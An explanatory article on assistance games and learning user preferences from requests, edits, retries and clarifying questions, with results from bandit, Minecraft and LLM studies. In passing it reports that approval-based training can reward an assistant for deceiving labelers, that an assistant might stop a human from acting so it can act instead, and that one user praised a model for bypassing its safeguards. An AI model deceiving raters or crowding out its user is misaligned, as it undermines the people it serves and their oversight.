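If a person already knows the best option and asks for it more often than any other, the assistant can choose whatever she has requested most. It then makes only a finite number of mistakes on average, however long they continue. But the same method can fail permanently with someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose she would enjoy lentil soup half the time and tomato soup 80 percent of the time, but she dislikes her first bowl of tomato. If she always asks for the soup with the better record so far, and the assistant serves whichever she has requested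 most, they can settle on lentil soup forever.

A robot that knows a person is still learning which soup she likes can serve each soup now and then, whatever she asks for. If her most frequent request is always the soup with the best record so far, this makes the average loss per meal shrink toward zero over time.

Chan and colleagues trained assistants for several simulated humans, who had 50 rounds to find the best of four options. Each option gave a reward of 0 or 1 with its own unknown probability. The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward:

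| How the simulated human chooses | Assistant knows her rule | Assistant thinks she already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the option with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a reward and switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Chooses each option as often as she thinks it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that look good or that she has seldom tried | +2.43 | +1.28 |

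The second rule performs poorly alone but reveals every reward to the assistant, and it gained the most from assistance. With assistance, its regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best human rule without assistance. A human who learns worse alone can therefore form a better team with the assistant.

To choose among *N* options with an error probability of at most *f*, the assistant must get at least (1 − *f*) log<sub>2</sub> *N* − 1 bits of information about the best option from her requests. With 16 options and a 10 percent chance of error, the minimum is 2.6 bits. Across twelve simulated rules, regret was lower when the first five requests revealed more about the best option (correlation −0.82).

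These people are simulated, and a real person may follow none of the four learning rules. An assistant trained for the wrong rule also sometimes lowered the reward, although one trained for the first rule in the table helped with all four.

The second rule also works so well partly because the assistant can override her requests. When she reports a failure by asking for a bad option, the assistant doesn't have to choose it. In other versions of the game, the assistant sees her choices only when they take effect, so each report can also reduce the payoff. Chan and colleagues found the rule less attractive in those versions.

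## What this implies for systems that learn preferences

Some of the input that AI assistants learn from serves only to inform them, as when a paid labeler marks the better of two answers. The rest comes from people trying to get something done, for instance by rewriting a draft or asking for another one. Codes matter mainly for this second kind, because the best action for a person's task may not be the most informative one.

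### Which feedback has a double role

| Input | Direct effect on the person's task | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison label for training | None | Which of two answers is better |
| Like or thumbs-up | Almost none | She liked it, or wants more like it |
| Reply to a question | A short delay | Whatever she states |
| Edit | Repairs the draft | What was wrong with it |
| Retry | Produces another answer | Something was wrong |
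| Correction in a shared workspace | Undoes a mistake | This step was wrong, and perhaps similar ones |
| Abandoned task | Saves her time | She gave up, or she had what she needed |

A comparison label serves almost entirely to communicate. Being informative takes the labeler only time, and everyone knows what "the first one is better" means. But each comparison carries at most one bit, and it shows what the labeler approves of, which may not be what helps. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that approval tends not to reflect a decision's later effects. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, labelers can also approve an answer because it fooled them, so training on these labels can reward deception. Such training also discourages clarifying questions, because labelers usually judge one response at a time.

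An edit can carry far more information, and the user has her own reasons to make it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how writing and coding assistants can learn from the edits in their logs. An edit can serve as a comparison between two versions, as an example to imitate, or as a score that rates drafts higher when they need less editing.

Edits are hard to learn from because people stop editing when further changes aren't worth the effort. Suppose a user's ideal email has 80 words and the assistant drafts one with 200. Each word she cuts takes 0.4 points of effort, and an email *d* words away from her ideal loses 0.01*d*² points. She stops at 100 words because cutting another word would take more effort than it is worth. An assistant that treats her final version as ideal will write 100 words next time. She will leave that draft alone, so the assistant never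 learns that she wanted 80.

She could teach it by cutting the first email to 80 words, which loses 4 points once and saves 4 on every later email. Or an assistant that knows how much effort editing takes could infer 80 from her 100-word version. But if she teaches and the assistant also corrects for effort, the next draft has 60 words. If adding words takes as much effort as cutting them, she leaves that draft alone too.

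Retries and abandoned tasks are harder to interpret. Suppose 70 percent of answers satisfy the user. Of the satisfied users, 90 percent leave without comment, as do 60 percent of the dissatisfied ones, and the rest ask for another answer. When a user leaves, the probability that she was satisfied rises only from 70 to 78 percent. If dissatisfied users always asked again, anyone who left would have been satisfied.

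Real conversations are noisy in this way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined implicit feedback in LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. Prompts that drew positive feedback tended to be lower in quality, and in one example a user responded positively after getting a model to bypass its safeguards. The researchers then used negative feedback to help a stronger model produce better answers for training, with mixed results.

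Designers can limit the noise by choosing which actions to learn from. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that drafts plans and emails and summarizes the user's changes. When she edits an email, it learns from changes in style, such as "Thanks" instead of "Best regards", but not from changes in content, such as a corrected date. *Promptile* (2026) suggests fragments of a user's earlier prompts and tracks whether she accepts, rejects, replaces or revises them. If she repeatedly rewrites a certain kind of preference, the system keeps her version for similar occasions. Waiting for repetition filters out accidents, but the user has to make the same correction several times.

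Some evidence about people's preferences comes from what they did before the assistant arrived. On the podcast TalkRL, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of an unbroken vase on a table. The vase would be easy to knock over and hard to repair, so someone probably wants it intact. Nobody arranged the room to teach the robot, so the robot should interpret the arrangement literally.

### Design choices and what they cost

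The most direct remedy is an explicit channel, which lets the person state her preference or the assistant ask about it. If the answer arrives before the assistant has to interpret her actions, it fixes the information structure, because the assistant then knows the preference behind those actions. Suppose a question in the left/right game reveals the preference but lowers the payoff by *c*, which reflects the user's time and the effort of putting a preference into words. Asking then yields 1 − *c*, which is better than silence if *c* is below 0.5 but better than a working code only if *c* is below 0.2. If one preference has a probability of 95 percent, silence already yields 0.95, so the question is worth asking only if *c* is below 0.05.

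The assistant can also show the human what it currently believes about her goal. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, consider a robot arm that helps someone with a motor impairment to eat. While the robot learns whether she wants the fork, she also needs to understand what it has learned. In the block game, a literal assistant with a mistaken belief would still build the wrong shape despite the display, but the human would know in advance that she needs another way to tell it what she wants. However, reading a display takes attention, and a summary of a complicated belief may omit the part that is wrong.

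A person can learn the assistant's code only if it stays the same for long enough. In the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human keeps her code steady and the assistant adapts, but ordinary users won't run a planner. The researchers note that when the payoff is shared, either party would choose the best equilibrium if it could commit first. In principle, then, the assistant could be the steady party and announce any changes, though it would keep known mistakes for longer. Suppose users need 20 interactions to get used to an update, lose 0.3 points in each, and gain 0.05 in every interaction after that. They would recover their losses only after 140 interactions. A clear announcement could shorten the learning period.

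An interface should also offer enough distinct actions for users to signal what they want without harming the task. If a user can only press "retry", and there are four equally likely things she might want changed, an assistant that tries them in random order needs 2.5 attempts on average. With four labeled buttons, it needs one. This makes the interface more like an action-separable game, in which every preference has its own best action. The buttons help only if reading the labels takes less effort than the 1.5 failed attempts they save on average. Without labels, the user and the assistant would again need a code for what each button means. An undo button also helps, because it makes it easier for the user to reverse an action she took as a signal.

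Finally, designers can reward the assistant for serving the user's preference instead of matching her action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant should complement what the user does, whereas autocomplete tools for programmers mostly predict it. For example, an assistant rewarded this way would write the 80-word email the user prefers instead of copying her 100-word one. In the picture-hanging problem, this change to the payoff made linear codes optimal. But the assistant can't observe the preference, so a mistaken model of the user can lead it to replace a version she was content to send. Some tasks, such as carrying a table together, also require the assistant to match the user's action.

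### Fixing a model of the human

All these changes make it easier for two parties to coordinate. Researchers who train assistants often avoid the joint problem by fixing a model of how a human with each preference behaves, as Fern and colleagues did, and searching only for the assistant's best response to it. The assistant then faces a POMDP in which θ is hidden.

In the left/right game, this makes the payoff linear in the assistant's rule, so the dip in payoff between the two codes disappears. If the modeled human goes right when she wants B, the assistant should serve B after "right". If the modeled human always goes left, the best response earns 0.5, and the assistant can't tell from the calculation that the pair could have earned 0.8.

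Laidlaw and colleagues credit the general equivalence with a POMDP to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah and colleagues, which also explains why the approach is attractive. A system for reward learning has two separate modules. One estimates what the person wants, and the other acts on the estimate. An assistant combines the two, so it can plan to learn something later. On TalkRL, Shah describes three benefits:

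- The assistant can plan around answers it doesn't have yet. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office, and doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so it makes the crust, waits for her to come home and then asks.
- It asks only what matters for its plans. A module that just wants to learn θ might ask Alice where she would hide if Martians landed.
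- It can learn and help during the same task. When it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

These benefits disappear if all the communication happens before any action, since the two approaches are then equivalent. Alternating between the learning and acting modules every ten steps doesn't restore the benefits, because neither module takes the other's future steps into account.

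Shah adds that the comparison is about how a system acts, not how developers train it. Developers could train a system on comparison labels and have it behave like an assistant. The analysis also assumes optimal agents, and an optimal assistant must track a probability for every possible preference, which is impractical if there are many.

*Human-AI Collaboration* responds to this difficulty by splitting the problem in two. Researchers can study preference learning with a single agent, and separately study coordination with an assistant that already knows the reward. Each half is easier, but the split removes implicit signaling.

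### A Minecraft assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues kept both halves and showed that the shortcut can work even in their Minecraft game, where the goal is one of 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Only the human sees the plan of the house. The space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and a mistake loses 1. The researchers took the houses from a collection of human designs and tested the assistant on houses it hadn't seen in training.

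The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly in response to rewards, but the assistant built almost nothing. Its reward depended partly on the human's actions, and even sensible guesses about an unknown house were often wrong, so it soon learned to leave the blocks alone. When the researchers rewarded it only for its own actions and added a training signal for correct blocks, it built 7 percent of the house. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might try to stop the human from acting so that it could act instead.

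The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search method adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, uses those predictions to compare possible futures. This assistant built 27 percent of the house. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so extra computation during use doesn't explain the improvement.

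The result depends on the human model, and the paper compares eight. Two maximized reward, three imitated recorded players, and three combined imitation with planning. The recordings covered 18 sessions with five people, and an experienced player acted as the assistant in half of the sessions. The table shows one model of each type. A lower prediction error means the model predicted people's actions better.

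| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates people and plans | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

Assistants trained with the reward-maximizing models did worst when paired with other simulated humans. Those trained with models that combined imitation and planning did best, so Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these models to compare AssistanceZero with two other training methods. The first produced an autocomplete-style assistant that learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions and acted only when it was confident of the human's next move. The second trained a version of this assistant further to imitate the experienced player, much as developers train language models on example answers.

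| Assistant | House finished | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

There was no comparison with an assistant trained on human ratings. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left was helpful.

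Sixteen people then took part in a user study in which each built the same house five times. The first round was for practice. In the other four, they worked alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. They were also impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two incorrect blocks, it broke similar ones.

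The study was small, but it shows that real people can benefit from an assistant trained on a fixed human model. The participants had a picture of the finished house in front of them, so the study doesn't cover people who are still working out what they want.

### When people adapt to the assistant

A fixed model of human behavior leaves out how people change as they get to know the assistant. A builder who notices that the assistant generalizes from corrections might start breaking one wrong block and waiting for it to remove the rest. An assistant that expects her to fix every wrong block herself could misread the pause.

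Collecting new data doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose designers record people playing the left/right game with an assistant that always serves A. Everyone goes left, so the model learns that people always go left, and no response to that model does better than serving A. If the designers deploy the assistant, record people again and retrain, they get the same result every time, because they are improving one rule at a time and that process can't turn silence into signaling.

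Laidlaw and colleagues reduced this risk by including sessions with a human assistant, whom people could expect to understand their signals. Even so, the model they chose predicted people somewhat less well when they had an assistant (an error of 2.20) than when they did not (1.98).

Designers can also model how the person changes. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI coach for drone racing with simulated learners whose skill changed after successes and failures. The coach shared control of the drone and stepped back when a mistake would help the learner improve. In a study with 33 people, lap times fell by 27.9 percent after 40 minutes of training with this coach, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 percent with two other AI coaches. The learner wants a good lap now and the coach wants her to fly well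 alone later, so this isn't an assistance game. But it shows that the shortcut can handle a changing person if designers have a usable model of how she changes.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) has the assistant infer a person's biases along with her preference, instead of assuming them. This protects against wrong assumptions about her biases but gives the assistant more to learn. With ten preferences and five possible biases, it has to consider 50 combinations, and one action may fit several of them.

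### Assistants based on language models

A chat assistant can ask questions in plain language, so much recent work concerns when it should ask them. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a model samples several responses to estimate its uncertainty, then asks, declines or answers. Of the 1,832 real search questions in the test, 58.5 percent were ambiguous, with three possible meanings on average. A model that had every fact but picked a meaning at random would give the intended answer only about 61 percent of the time, so asking could help a great deal.

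Clarifying questions help only if the model can use the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that giving the right answer after a clarification remains the bottleneck. Suppose a question has three equally likely meanings and the model knows the answer to each of them half the time. A perfect clarifying question raises its success rate from one in six to one in two, and the remaining failures occur because the model doesn't know the answer, even though it knows what the user meant.

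*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole conversations by how much value a model loses compared with a strong reference strategy. A model can lose value by asking after the meaning is clear, answering too early, or coping only with tidy replies. The users are simulated, as in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, where the language model GPT-4o played the user and supplied the missing information only if the question matched one in the dataset. A real person might have answered an unexpected question. These tests also treat replies as pure messages, so they measure how well a model uses an explicit channel, not how well it interprets actions.

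*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) infers a person's goal from both their instruction and their actions. Its assistant was more accurate when it kept updating its estimate of the goal while helping, but almost as helpful when it stopped. In one failure, it inferred that the person wanted a blue gem when she wanted a green one, and confidently acted on that mistake. A more hesitant version sometimes succeeded in that case but was less accurate overall.

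Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a full assistance game. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would score the conversation against the real goal. In a programming task, hidden tests could reward the assistant for finding bugs the user had missed. This is still only a proposal, and it relies on the same shortcut, since the simulated user would have to behave like real ones.

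### Preferences that people can't state

One objection to explicit channels is that people can't describe many of their preferences. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026), Lawrence Chan revisits the assistive bandit work and still thinks an assistant should allow for people who are learning what they like. But Chan thinks it is far from obvious how to build this into practical algorithms. The original project avoided the question by training neural networks in simulation, and Chan thinks a simple application to real human data would have made the project much stronger.

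Asking a user what she wants isn't enough, but a partial answer still helps. If she can't say how long her email should be, she can still say who will read it, which leaves the assistant less to infer from her edits. The assistant can also offer two drafts, since people can often recognize what they want even when they can't describe it.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids the problem by having the assistant increase the person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions can influence what happens later. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, a list of research in the field, includes a project that trains language-model agents to do the same. In the kitchen example, such a robot would try to keep both soup and salad possible. It wouldn't need a code for θ, but it would have no basis for choosing a dish once it could no longer keep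 both possible.

### Whether language models already know the code

Another objection is that language models have learned human conventions from text, so little of the coordination problem remains. This is largely convincing for words. A user and a language model don't have to work out what "make it shorter" means, whereas the players in the left/right game start with no convention.

Conventions give less guidance about what actions mean than about what words mean. No rule of English determines whether a user who closes a chat is satisfied, or how much effort she thinks an edit is worth. People can also change what they do when the software adds a button or uses edits differently, and a model can't learn the new pattern from older text. The mixed results from real chat logs fit this view, although stronger models may interpret the same logs better.

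The Minecraft results suggest that predicting people isn't enough to help them either, since the autocomplete assistant built only 2.3 percent of the house. This is weak evidence about language models, because the assistant was a much smaller network trained only on building sessions. A more direct test would have a current language model infer what people meant from their edits, retries and departures, ask those people what they had meant, and check how often the model was right, both before and after a change to the interface.
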